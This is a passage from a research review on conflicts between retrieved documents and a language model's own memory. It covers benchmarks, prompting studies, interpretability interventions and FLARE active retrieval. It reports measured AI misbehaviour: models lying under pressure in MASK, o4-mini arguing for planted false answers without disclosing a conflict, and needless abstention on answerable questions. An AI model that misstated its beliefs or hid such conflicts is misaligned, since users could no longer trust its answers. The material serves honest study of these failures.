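Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, instead reward a model for choosing whichever source is right. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, and altered the answers in the accompanying documents by varying amounts. "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene" or, at the absurd end, "Blob Lawnface". In plain words, their three measures are:

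accuracy = P(the final answer is right, given that at least one source is right)

context bias = P(the model uses the passage, given that only its remembered answer is right)

prior bias = P(the model uses its remembered answer, given that only the passage is right)

When GPT-4o's memory was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 60.8% of the time and kept its correct answer 32.7% of the time. Claude Opus did better, following the wrong document 31.3% of the time and keeping its correct answer 58.5% of the time. When only the document was right, both models followed it about 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately included many more errors than an ordinary search would return, so these figures don't estimate how often deployed systems go wrong.

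The study gives two sets of figures for context bias. The rates above come from its breakdown of each model's choices, but its summary puts GPT-4o's context bias at 30.4%, exactly half the rate above. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The summary probably divides by all the cases in which either source was right, rather than only those in which memory was right. The accuracy it reports for GPT-4o, 61.5%, is consistent with this, since it is the average of the model's success rates in the two kinds of case (32.7% and 90.3%).

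A model that always followed its documents would score 100% on FaithEval's science questions, but only 50% on a version of ClashEval where the document is right in half the cases and the model's memory is right in the other half. A model that ignored every document would also score 50% on that version. ClashEval is therefore the better test of judgement, but a model earns no credit on either benchmark for telling the user that the sources disagree.

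### Reporting both answers

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should detect a conflict, locate the disputed information and give both answers rather than silently choosing one, so that the user can decide. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo on all three tasks. For each of 9,083 topics, the model wrote a short text from memory, and the researchers then swapped names, dates or other terms to make a conflicting version.

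For detection, they showed the model one version and asked whether it conflicted with the model's parametric memory. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo detected only 14.4% of the conflicts, although almost every conflict it reported was real. A prompt that had it recall relevant information from memory and then check the text sentence by sentence raised this to 72.8%, but also caused more false alarms.

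Locating the conflict was harder. The researchers asked the model whether the text conflicted with its knowledge on the specific point a question raised. The best prompt reached an F1 score of 0.62, where 1 means no missed conflicts and no false alarms. The researchers' own prompt, which set out a detailed procedure, reached 0.54. In the third test, the prompt asked for one answer from the text and another from memory. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo got both right 3.1% of the time, mostly because it gave only one answer. With a prompt that separated the two sources more clearly and repeated the question, it got both right 56.9% of the time.

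The percentages are weak evidence about current systems, because GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model and passages with swapped names are unconvincing. The three goals still describe something that accuracy and context-following rates miss. When a model has good grounds for preferring one answer, it can still give both and mark one as more likely, so giving two answers need not be less useful than giving one.

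Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, found that AI agents that store notes about a user recognised contradictions in those notes more reliably than they responded sensibly, by adjusting their confidence or asking a useful question. The notes were text in the prompt, so the result may not apply to parametric memory.

### When a prompt to check makes things worse

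*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) shows that asking a model to check each passage before using it can backfire. A developer might try such a prompt if disclosure is rare. Lai and Huang tested six models on 3,629 questions about dated news events. The older group has 1,827 questions about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported training cutoffs of the five models that answered it. The newer group has 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs.

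Each model first answered without a passage, or abstained. If it answered correctly, the researchers counted the question as known to that model. They then gave it one of three passages of similar length: a true one supporting the right answer, a false one supporting a planted answer, or an insufficient one that left the question open. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and sorted the replies into correct answers, planted answers, abstentions and other errors. Lai and Huang use "adoption" to mean the share of replies to false passages that gave the planted answer, which is a context-following rate.

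The "Baseline" prompt warns that the passage may be wrong and tells the model to give the answer it believes correct if the passage conflicts with its own knowledge. The "Verify" prompt tells the model to check whether the passage is sufficient, relevant and consistent, and to abstain if it isn't. It also tells the model to base its answer primarily on the passage, although the model may use its own knowledge to catch obvious errors. When asked whom Joe Biden nominated to lead the US health department in December 2020, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered Xavier Becerra without a passage, and again under Baseline with a false passage. Under Verify, it gave the false answer from the passage, Julian Castro.

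The table shows what happened across all the questions when the prompt changed from Baseline to Verify.

| Model | Adoption of false answers, older events | Accuracy with true passages, older events | Adoption of false answers, newer events | Accuracy with true passages, newer events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% | 92.0% → 91.2% | 86.9% → 78.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% | 80.5% → 94.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |
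| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% → 91.6% | 84.2% → 65.8% | 94.1% → 94.0% | 86.6% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% | 93.4% → 89.0% | 82.7% → 63.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% → 86.8% | 82.9% → 65.0% | 88.8% → 76.9% | 82.0% → 62.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not tested | not tested | 71.6% → 60.9% | 71.6% → 56.0% |

On older events, Verify made every model worse with both true and false passages. With false passages, it mostly replaced correct answers with false ones. GPT-5.1 had answered correctly under Baseline in 92% of the cases where it newly adopted a false answer. With true passages, Verify mostly caused needless abstention, which accounts for 97.5% of the correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost. GPT-5.1 answered 958 questions correctly under Baseline whichever passage it saw, and Verify made it both accept the false passage and abstain with the true one on 186 of these.

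The models' adoption of planted answers rose more on known questions than on unknown ones. GPT-5.1's adoption rate rose by 37.3 points on known questions and 13.9 on unknown ones, while o4-mini's rose by 60.4 and 41.1 points. DeepSeek-V3's rate rose by 16.4 points on known questions and hardly at all on unknown ones, but it had already adopted 91.6% of the planted answers to unknown questions under Baseline, so the rate had little room to rise.

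On newer events, closed-book accuracy was at most 10%, and only o4-mini adopted significantly more false answers under Verify. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted fewer, but of the 247 questions on which it stopped giving the planted answer, it abstained on 243 and answered four correctly.

When the passage is insufficient, measured honesty again depends heavily on the standard for abstention. Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 abstained on only 5.3% of the older questions with these passages, but on 59.7% of the newer ones. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* would count most of the older replies as failures. *Divide-Then-Align* would accept many of them, because GPT-5.1 knew roughly 78% of the answers to the older questions.

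The "Verify" prompt both asks for a check and gives the passage priority. To separate these effects, Lai and Huang compared four prompts on the 902 most recent questions. "Passage-first" gives the passage priority without asking for a check, and "Soft" tells the model to weigh both sources but prefer its own knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The figures are adoption rates with false passages.

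| Model | Baseline | Soft | Verify | Passage-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 97.0% |
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 69.0% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.1% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 92.0% | 79.2% | 96.7% |

Giving the passage priority increased adoption in all five models, and switching from Passage-first to Verify reduced it in all five, so the priority rule seems to cause the harm. Verify's check may well help a little, but the prompts also differ in wording, and some of the reduction could come from Verify encouraging abstention more strongly than Passage-first does. Lai and Huang didn't test Soft with true passages, so o4-mini, which had a low adoption rate under Soft, might also reject true passages under that prompt.

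They also tried two prompts to recover the lost answers. "Adversarial-Aware" warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to trust its own knowledge in a conflict. On older events, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had swapped for planted ones under Verify, and 611 of 707 for o4-mini. Across the five models, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of these answers, while accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of Baseline. On the 902 recent questions, it cut o4-mini's adoption of planted answers to 75.2%, but accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 points. "Knowledge-Anchor", which has the model settle on its own answer before reading the passage, did worse, with adoption at 84.1%.

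Adversarial-Aware isn't suitable everywhere, though. It works well when the model's knowledge is good and up to date, but people often add retrieval because that knowledge is lacking or out of date.

The design has weaknesses. No human checked how Gemini sorted the replies, although a second model, GPT-5.1, agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 200. All the questions are in English, and each comes with a single passage that names no source. Lai and Huang also treat most of their comparisons as exploratory. The largest effects, such as o4-mini's 53-point rise on older events, are too big for these problems to explain.

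The main limitation for measuring honesty is that every prompt ends by telling the model to output only the final answer, so the models had no opportunity to disclose a conflict. In a small follow-up, Lai and Huang took 31 newer questions that o4-mini had answered correctly both closed-book and under Baseline, but wrongly under Verify. They asked it to state what it knew, compare that with the passage and then answer. It still gave the false answer in 27 cases, and it never mentioned its earlier answer or reported a conflict. In some of the longer replies, it argued for the false claim. The cases were few and hand-picked, but they suggest that a model given space to explain itself won't always disclose a conflict.

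### Comparing statements with beliefs

The MASK benchmark, from Ren and colleagues, tests honesty more directly. Each of its 1,500 examples pairs a checkable fact with a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request to write a press statement for an organisation that would prefer a different figure. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. A language model extracts the claim from each reply. If the neutral answers agree, a program compares them with the claim made under pressure.

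The models in the main table, all from early 2025 or before, lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which is good evidence that accuracy can't be used to measure honesty. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its earlier reply had been true, its answers matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time.

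The headline honesty score is 1 − P(lie), so evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief count the same as truthful answers. A model that never answered would get a perfect score, so researchers should report evasion and abstention alongside the score. No model in the main comparison was openly truthful in more than 46% of the examples.

One of MASK's six categories, "Situation-Provided Facts," resembles retrieval. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The benchmark includes no neutral questions in this category because the facts are already in the prompt. In a context-memory conflict, the text in the prompt may be false, so this category doesn't test what a model does when a document contradicts its memory.

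A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that applies MASK's comparison of belief and statement to retrieved documents, though such a study may exist. *Divide-Then-Align* trains retrieval systems for what it calls honesty, but this means refusing questions that neither the model's own knowledge nor the documents can answer. The "honesty vector" in CtrlA, an active-retrieval system, changes a model's behaviour and doesn't measure whether its statements match its beliefs.

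### Does the closed-book answer show what the model believes?

Without such a test, a departure from the closed-book answer does not show that a model is dishonest. One reason is that a single closed-book answer may be a guess rather than a belief. FutureBench uses only one answer, whereas MASK requires several consistent ones. Repeating the question would easily fix this problem.

The more serious objection is the one from the Tesla example, that reading a passage can change a belief. FutureBench can test this because its Baseline prompt asks for the answer the model believes is correct and doesn't encourage lying. With false passages, GPT-5.1 still gave the planted answer on 33.1% of the older questions it had answered correctly closed-book, compared with 21.9% for o4-mini, 63.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 74.1% for GPT-4.1 Mini. If we treated the closed-book answer as the belief, all of these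 replies would count as misstatements, even though the prompt asked for the model's honest view. More plausibly, the passages often changed what the models believed. The objection therefore looks sound, and a closed-book test probably overstates dishonesty by a wide margin.

With the Adversarial-Aware prompt, GPT-5.1 recovered almost all of its displaced answers even though the same false passage was still in the prompt. This shows that the model could still recall those answers with the passage present, but not that it still believed them when it gave the passage's answer instead. The recovery prompt also told the model that a passage contradicting its knowledge was likely to be wrong, which gave it a reason to return to its first view.

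A better comparison would use what the model believes after it has read the passage. The Baseline reply roughly measures this, and Verify then serves as the pressure prompt. By this measure, GPT-5.1 contradicted its own correct view on 552 of 1,825 older questions, or 30%, and o4-mini did so on 707, or 39%. In each case, changing only the instruction, and not the question or passage, led the model to replace its own correct answer with a false one. It would be wrong to call these answers lies, because the prompt told the models to rely mainly on the passage and left them no room to explain, and the checking steps might themselves have changed what they believed.

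Researchers might be able to read a model's beliefs from its activations instead of asking it. They train probes, small classifiers that take the activations as input, to separate true statements from false ones. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on collections of true and false claims and applied them to answers the model had generated itself. The results suggested that the probes may detect the model's own judgement of what is true, which can be wrong. An honesty test needs to measure that judgement. But probes often fail on material unlike their training data, and a prompt containing a persuasive false passage may be very unlike it.

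The simplest approach for now is to adapt MASK's method by showing the model the passage and asking it several neutral questions about what is true, in a separate conversation so that an earlier answer doesn't influence the reply. In the worked example, this would give a single honesty score instead of a range of 40% to 100%. If the model still believed its remembered answer in 15 of the 60 cases where it gave the passage's answer, and didn't disclose this, its honesty score would be 85%, while its accuracy would still be 30%.

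## What happens inside the model when the sources compete?

The experiments described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Other researchers study the model's internal processing to find where retrieved text and parametric memory interact, and whether intervening there can change the model's answer.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" The prompt supports "Rome", but the model's weights favour "Paris". In the simplest account, attention heads copy "Rome" from the first sentence to the final position, where the model produces its answer. Feed-forward blocks, acting as stores of facts, respond to "France" and "capital" by adding a vector that favours "Paris". The answer then depends on which contribution is stronger. Experiments support the attention part of this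 account fairly well, but results conflict on the role of the feed-forward blocks and on whether any component serves only one source.

### How researchers look inside

A typical probe for conflict computes

P(conflict) = σ(x · w),

where x is the activation vector, w is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. If a probe works on prompts it wasn't trained on, the activations must contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt. The model may still make no use of that information.

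The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the matrix that normally follows the last layer, which ranks the possible output words as if the model had stopped there. This shows at which layer an answer becomes the top-ranked word, but not which component moved it there. Readings from early layers can also mislead, because the model learned that matrix for use on the last layer's output.

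To test whether a component affects the model's answer, researchers have to intervene on it. They can knock it out by setting its output to zero and see how the answer changes. A change shows that the component mattered, but later layers rarely receive a zero in normal use, so some of the change may come from general disruption to the model. Activation patching is less disruptive. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer shifts. The result depends on which two prompts they choose.

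### When a conflict becomes detectable

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes on the activations of Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B. Each question came with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer the model gave without a passage. The probes were trained to classify which kind of passage was in the prompt, using only the activations at the final position, just before the first word of the answer.

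In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes did no better than chance in the earliest layers. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layers 13 and 14, then declined slightly. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern on three datasets. After layer 14, probes on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks did clearly worse than probes on the residual stream, so the later blocks probably add little new information about the conflict.

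A second set of probes, applied only to the contradicting passages, predicted whether the model would give the passage's answer or the remembered one. These probes also worked, but their accuracy kept rising until layer 16 or 17. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after it has registered the conflict. The later rise is consistent with this, but the choice of source may simply be harder for a probe to predict than the conflict. When Llama3-8B was about to use the passage rather than its memory, a few of the numbers in its residual stream also stood out more from the rest between layers 20 and 30, while the overall size of the vector stayed about the same.

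The 90% figure may overstate how well the probes detect conflict between a passage and the model's memory. It comes from passages with swapped names, which often retain traces of the original answer, so a probe could learn to recognize edited text instead. The similar pattern on the fluent passages from Xie and colleagues makes this less likely. Training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another would be a stronger test.

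If the signal is real, a system could use it to warn the user about a conflict before the model answers. A probe needs no extra prompt and very little computation. Asking the model directly is less reliable, since GPT-3.5-turbo missed most conflicts when Wang and colleagues tried this. The group that reported the signal later developed SpARE, a method for steering which source the model uses.

### Memory heads and context heads

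Jin and colleagues traced prompts like the one about France through GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and the larger GPT-J, using only countries whose capitals the model knew. Knocking out feed-forward blocks in the early layers of GPT-2 XL changed its predictions a lot, but knocking out late ones had little or no effect. At the final position, the attention blocks in the middle and late layers mattered most.

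The researchers then stopped the final position from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. They found that it drew first on the relation in the question ("capital"), then on the subject ("France"), and then on the false sentence. When GPT-2 XL was going to answer Paris, hiding "Rome" from the final position made Paris more likely, but hiding "France" in the same sentence made Paris less likely. Jin and colleagues conclude that the remembered answer also reaches the final position through attention. Early feed-forward blocks add facts about the country to the vector at "France", and a later attention head carries one of those facts, Paris, to the final position.

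In another test, the prompt included a true sentence about the capital before the false one. GPT-2 XL then gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, but it copied that answer from the prompt instead of recalling it. This may help explain why a model is more likely to keep a remembered answer when the prompt merely mentions it, as in the Beyoncé example.

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads. Some in the middle and late layers mainly promoted the remembered answer, while others mainly promoted the passage's answer. Jin and colleagues call the first group memory heads and the second context heads. They think the conflict arises where the outputs of the two groups combine.

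PH3, their method for controlling the conflict, removes one group of heads. To score a head, they run the model on the normal prompt and on a version with a placeholder in place of "Rome". They then repeat the normal run, but swap in that head's activation from the placeholder run and hold all other heads fixed. The score is the resulting change in P(Rome) − P(Paris). Finally, they zero out the heads that most favour the unwanted source.

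Across eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, removing heads raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, or the share of passage answers from 50.3% to 88.8%, depending on which heads were removed. Removing heads identified using facts about capitals also affected answers about other facts. In Llama2-7B, for instance, it raised the share of remembered answers about official languages from 18.8% to 73.7%. Removing heads may also damage other abilities, which Jin and colleagues didn't test.

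### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, dispute the division of attention heads into two kinds. They gave Gemma-2b questions about capitals in three forms: with no conflict, with a single false sentence, and with a coherent false passage. Removing almost any component made the remembered answer less likely in the first form and more likely in the third. With a single false sentence, removing some components made the remembered answer more likely, and removing others made it less likely. Across the model's 26 layers, only six attention blocks and one feed-forward block made the remembered answer more likely in all three forms when removed.

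Individual heads reversed too. Knocking out one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the passage's answer by 0.13 with a single false sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with a coherent passage. Of the four most influential heads in the single-sentence test, two changed sides in this way. (The paper calls these four "context heads". Under Jin and colleagues' definition they would be memory heads, since removing them helped the passage's answer, but the reversal is the same.)

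Li and colleagues use the term "superposition" when one attention head carries both retrieved and parametric information and its effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers. Their results show that a label given to a head based on one kind of passage may be wrong for another. This doesn't refute Jin and colleagues' measurements, which mostly used single sentences.

Superposition also makes it risky to change several heads at once. With a coherent false passage, Gemma-2b gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Knocking out the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and knocking out the top three raised it to 0.24, but knocking out the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then stop behaving as they did when the researchers tested them alone.

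Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-layer transformer that has one head per layer. It learns two tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and repeating a word that followed a trigger earlier in the text. The second head ends up doing both. When the tasks collide, the model gives the remembered answer if

exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃,

where C₂ and C₁ set how strongly the head attends to the subject and to the word in the text, and C₄ and C₃ set how strongly it writes the corresponding answers. Suppose the text is winning and a researcher removes both heads. Without the first head, the second can no longer find the word to copy, so it would have recalled the fact. Removing it as well throws away the memory that the researcher wanted to keep.

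### Running the model twice

Their remedy, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), first looks for dependable heads. Using only four examples, it scales each head's output up or down and measures the change in the probability of the desired answer. It keeps a small number of heads, such as five, that never hurt the desired answer under any type of conflict. The model then runs on the user's prompt without any changes, and the system saves the outputs of these heads. In a second run, it adds a multiple of each saved output to the same head:

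new output = output in second run + α × output saved from first run.

A positive α strengthens what the head did in the first run, and a negative α counteracts it. The saved outputs come from an unaltered run, so the other interventions can't distort them.

The table shows accuracy when the goal is to resist false text, averaged over six kinds of fact. JuICE selected its attention heads using only facts about capital cities. The "one run" version makes the changes without first saving the heads' outputs.

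| Model and method | No conflict | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, unmodified | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2b, PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-2b, one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2b, JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B, unmodified | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama2-7B, PH3 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama2-7B, one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
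| Llama2-7B, JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

With JuICE, Llama2-7B did about as well with a coherent false passage as with no conflict. The second run accounts for much of this improvement, adding 12 points in Llama2-7B and 21 in Gemma-2b. PH3 matched JuICE on single false sentences in Llama2-7B but did worse on coherent passages, as expected from the superposition argument.

The two papers report very different behavior for Llama2-7B before any intervention. Given short documents with false claims about capitals, the model kept its remembered answer 95.5% of the time in Jin and colleagues' test and never in Li and colleagues'. The documents were presumably not equally persuasive, so the baselines aren't comparable.

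JuICE can also push a model towards the passage. In Llama3-8B, it raised average accuracy on five datasets from 43.4% to 66.8%. Much of that gain came from tasks such as ending a familiar proverb in an unfamiliar way. On NQ-Swap, a set of real search questions with altered passages, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 35.3%. Someone must also decide in advance which source the model should use, and the extra run adds computation to every answer.

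### Switching off feed-forward blocks

Jin and colleagues found that late feed-forward blocks hardly mattered. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Llama3-8B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues treat each key and its value in a feed-forward block as a unit, count the unit as active if its activation is above zero, and compute for each layer

R = active units / all units,

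averaged over the tokens of an answer. They then subtract the average R for faithful answers from the average for unfaithful ones. The difference was largest in layers 20 to 29. ParamMute picks the eight layers with the largest differences and sets the output of their feed-forward blocks to zero.

High activity in these layers might be a sign of a wrong memory instead of a sign that the model is overriding a passage, because of how the researchers labelled answers as unfaithful. They asked the model each question five times without a passage and kept the answers it gave at least three times. GPT-4o and another model then judged whether each answer contradicted an accurate passage, so the labels separate wrong memories from right ones.

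Intervening gives better evidence. Switching off the eight blocks made the unfaithful answers less likely, and amplifying them made those answers more likely. The effect on faithful answers is unclear, because the paper's appendix describes them as becoming more likely in one place and slightly less likely in another.

ParamMute also includes a training step, using about 32,600 questions with passages. One part of the training raises the probability of the correct answer given the passage. The other penalises the model unless the passage makes that answer much more likely than it would be from memory:

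penalty = max(0, γ − log P(answer | question, passage) + log P(answer | question)),

where γ is the required margin. To see how much each step contributes, Huang and colleagues tested them separately on questions where the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right.

| Version of Llama3-8B-Instruct | Gives the passage's answer | Gives the remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
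| Suppression only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Suppression and training | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Suppression and training each achieve most of the gain alone. Adding training to suppression increases correct answers by about one point, while adding suppression to training leaves them almost unchanged and reduces answers from memory by 0.8 points. Suppression is therefore useful mainly to developers who can't train the model.

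The choice of which blocks to switch off makes some difference. When the researchers switched off randomly chosen feed-forward blocks and then trained the model, it answered correctly 67.7% of the time, worse than with training alone. Switching off the attention blocks in the selected layers gave 68.4%, only about one percentage point below the full method. These results are weak evidence that memory is stored mainly in the feed-forward blocks.

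The gains look much larger on ConFiQA, a benchmark of counterfactual passages, where ParamMute raised the context-following rate from 22.5% to 69.8%. An existing training method, KAFT, averaged 71.0% on the same test without switching anything off, though it answered from memory slightly more often. Because the passages are false, a higher score means the model repeats more false claims.

Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, also hold late feed-forward blocks responsible. They applied the logit lens to 500 conflict cases from Natural Questions. In 282 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but wasn't the final output, and in 128 of these it dropped from first place only at the last layer. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that stored memories overwrite the passage's answer. In their own example, though, the question asks how many episodes are in season 5 of a television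 series, and the model's final answer is "5", which it could have taken from the question.

CoRect requires neither training nor access to the right answer. It runs the model once with the full prompt and once with only the instructions, then looks for a word that the full prompt makes much more likely and that the model attends to in the text. It then finds the feed-forward blocks whose output lowers that word's score, and cancels or reverses that part of their output. It raised average accuracy on six datasets from 63.1% to 68.5% in Llama3-8B and from 40.1% to 53.5% in Llama2-13B. An older method that adjusts only the final word probabilities did slightly better than CoRect on NQ-Swap with Llama3-8B (80.1% against 79.3%), so intervening inside the model isn't always better. The extra run also makes CoRect slower than ordinary generation.

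### Common ground and model sizes

These studies find that the competition occurs mostly in the middle and late layers. Changing a few components in those layers can often recover the losing answer without retraining. Attention heads carry remembered facts as well as information from the passage, and the same head can support either source. This is evidence against the simple account in which attention supplies the passage and feed-forward blocks supply the memory.

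The dispute over late feed-forward blocks remains open. Jin and colleagues knocked out about five neighbouring layers at a time, at only one part of the prompt, whereas ParamMute switches off eight whole blocks at every position. If several blocks add the same fact, removing a few of them might change little. The models also differ, since Jin and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are both much older than Llama3-8B.

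Conflicts within a model's own memory seem to unfold differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* trained models on contradictory biographies of invented people and found that GPT-2 XL became uncertain only from layer 40 of 48, long after it had begun to settle on an answer. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that results from artificial conflicts apply to real ones. Copying activations from a model without the contradiction at the best single attention layer changed Qwen3-4B's answer in 59% of the artificial conflicts but only 27% of the real ones.

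All of this evidence comes from open models, because researchers need access to the activations. The probing results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while JuICE was tested on models with 1.6 to 8 billion, CoRect on 7 to 13 billion, and ParamMute on 0.5 to 14 billion. Unmodified Qwen2.5 models followed ConFiQA's passages less often at larger sizes, from 51% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters to 8% at 14 billion. With ParamMute, the rates were 68% and 72%, so the method still worked at the largest size tested. Whether it would work on a far larger commercial model is unknown.

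## How does active retrieval decide when to look something up?

The interventions described so far start with a passage already in the prompt. Active retrieval decides during generation whether to fetch one. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) proposed FLARE (Forward-Looking Active REtrieval), which is probably the best-known method. FLARE searches when the model gives a low probability to a word it is about to write.

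One search before answering is usually enough for a short factual question, but a longer answer may need facts that the question doesn't mention. A summary of Joe Biden's life, for example, might need the date he announced his presidential campaign, which a search for "Joe Biden" may not return. Some earlier systems therefore searched again every few tokens or every sentence, using the text just written as the query. But the next sentence is often about something different, and searching on a fixed schedule also fetches documents the model doesn't need.

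### Drafting a sentence and checking it

FLARE builds an answer one sentence at a time:

1. The system searches with the user's question, and the model writes the first sentence from the results.
2. The model drafts the next sentence from the question and the answer so far, with no documents in the prompt.
3. The system compares the probability of each token in the draft with a threshold, θ.
4. If every token reaches the threshold, the system keeps the draft.
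5. If any token falls short, the system turns the draft into a query, searches, puts the results before the question and has the model write the sentence again.
6. The system repeats steps 2 to 5 until the answer is complete. Each new search replaces the documents from the previous one.

In symbols, the next sentence is

the draft, if p(token) ≥ θ for every token in it; otherwise LM(documents, question, answer so far),

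where LM stands for what the language model writes when given that input. With θ = 0 the system never searches after the first sentence, and with θ = 1 it searches for practically every sentence. Because the model drafts without documents, the check is in effect a test of its parametric memory.

The draft may contain the mistake that the search is meant to fix. If the model writes that Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware, searching with that sentence may return pages about the wrong university. FLARE can avoid this in two ways. It can either delete every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β, and search with what remains, or have another model (gpt-3.5-turbo in the original system) write a question whose answer is the doubtful phrase, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods performed about equally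 well.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a variant in which the model writes its own search requests. Examples in the prompt show it how to insert a request such as "[Search(Ghana flag red meaning)]" in the middle of a sentence. The system stops the model, runs the search, removes the request from the text and lets the model continue. The model tended to make too few requests, so the researchers raised the logit of the opening bracket by 2. Too many requests disrupted the answer, so they also blocked the bracket for a few tokens after each search.

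### An example with one doubtful date

Suppose a model is writing a biography of Nikola Tesla and drafts the sentence "Tesla returned to Smiljan in 1875." The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Tesla | returned | to | Smiljan | in | 1875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.31 |

With θ = 0.8, the year alone triggers a search. With β = 0.4, the system also deletes the year from the query, leaving "Tesla returned to Smiljan in". It could instead search for "In which year did Tesla return to Smiljan?" If either query finds a biography that gives the year as 1873, the model writes the sentence again with the biography in the prompt and probably corrects the date.

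If the model had given "1875" a probability of 0.6, the system would still have searched, but the query would have included the wrong year. At 0.85, the system would have kept the false sentence without searching.

### The original results

Jiang and colleagues ran their 2023 tests on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that require two facts, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?" ASQA has ambiguous questions, and a good answer covers each possible meaning. For WikiAsp, the model writes a summary of a topic using the open web. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answers, except on WikiAsp, where an automatic metric measures factual consistency.

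| Dataset | No retrieval | One search at the start | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.2 | 39.4 | 51.0 |
| StrategyQA | 72.9 | 68.6 | 77.3 |
| ASQA | 33.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| WikiAsp | 47.1 | 52.4 | 53.4 |

FLARE came first on all four datasets, but only its gain on 2WikiMultihopQA is large. Even there, an older method that breaks the question into smaller ones reached 47.8, though it needed examples written by hand for the task. On StrategyQA, FLARE answered about ten more of the 229 test questions correctly than the model did without retrieval. FLARE brought no significant gain on two other datasets, one of dialogues and one of open-ended questions.

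Much of the improvement comes from searching with the upcoming sentence. When the system searched for every sentence on 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 39.0 with the previous sentence as the query and 48.8 with the draft of the next one. The variant with written search requests scored 42.4.

More searching didn't always help. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score levelled off once the system searched for more than 60% of sentences, and on StrategyQA it fell beyond 50%. This supports searching selectively, but it doesn't show that token probability is a good way to decide when to search.

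### Why a low probability is a poor sign of missing knowledge

FLARE relies on the model being well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it gives a probability of 70% are true. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that large models tend to be well calibrated. But Yao, Qi and colleagues (2024) object in *SeaKR* that models tend to state falsehoods confidently even when they lack the right knowledge. This can happen with outdated facts. A model trained when Argentina were world champions may still give that answer a very high probability after another team has won the title, in which case FLARE wouldn't check it.

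The system may also skip a search when the model drafts an "I don't know" reply. Every token in "I don't know when Tesla returned to Smiljan" may pass the threshold, since this is a common way to phrase such a reply. The system would then keep the sentence instead of looking up the date. This possibility follows from the rule, but how often it happens will depend on the model and the prompt.

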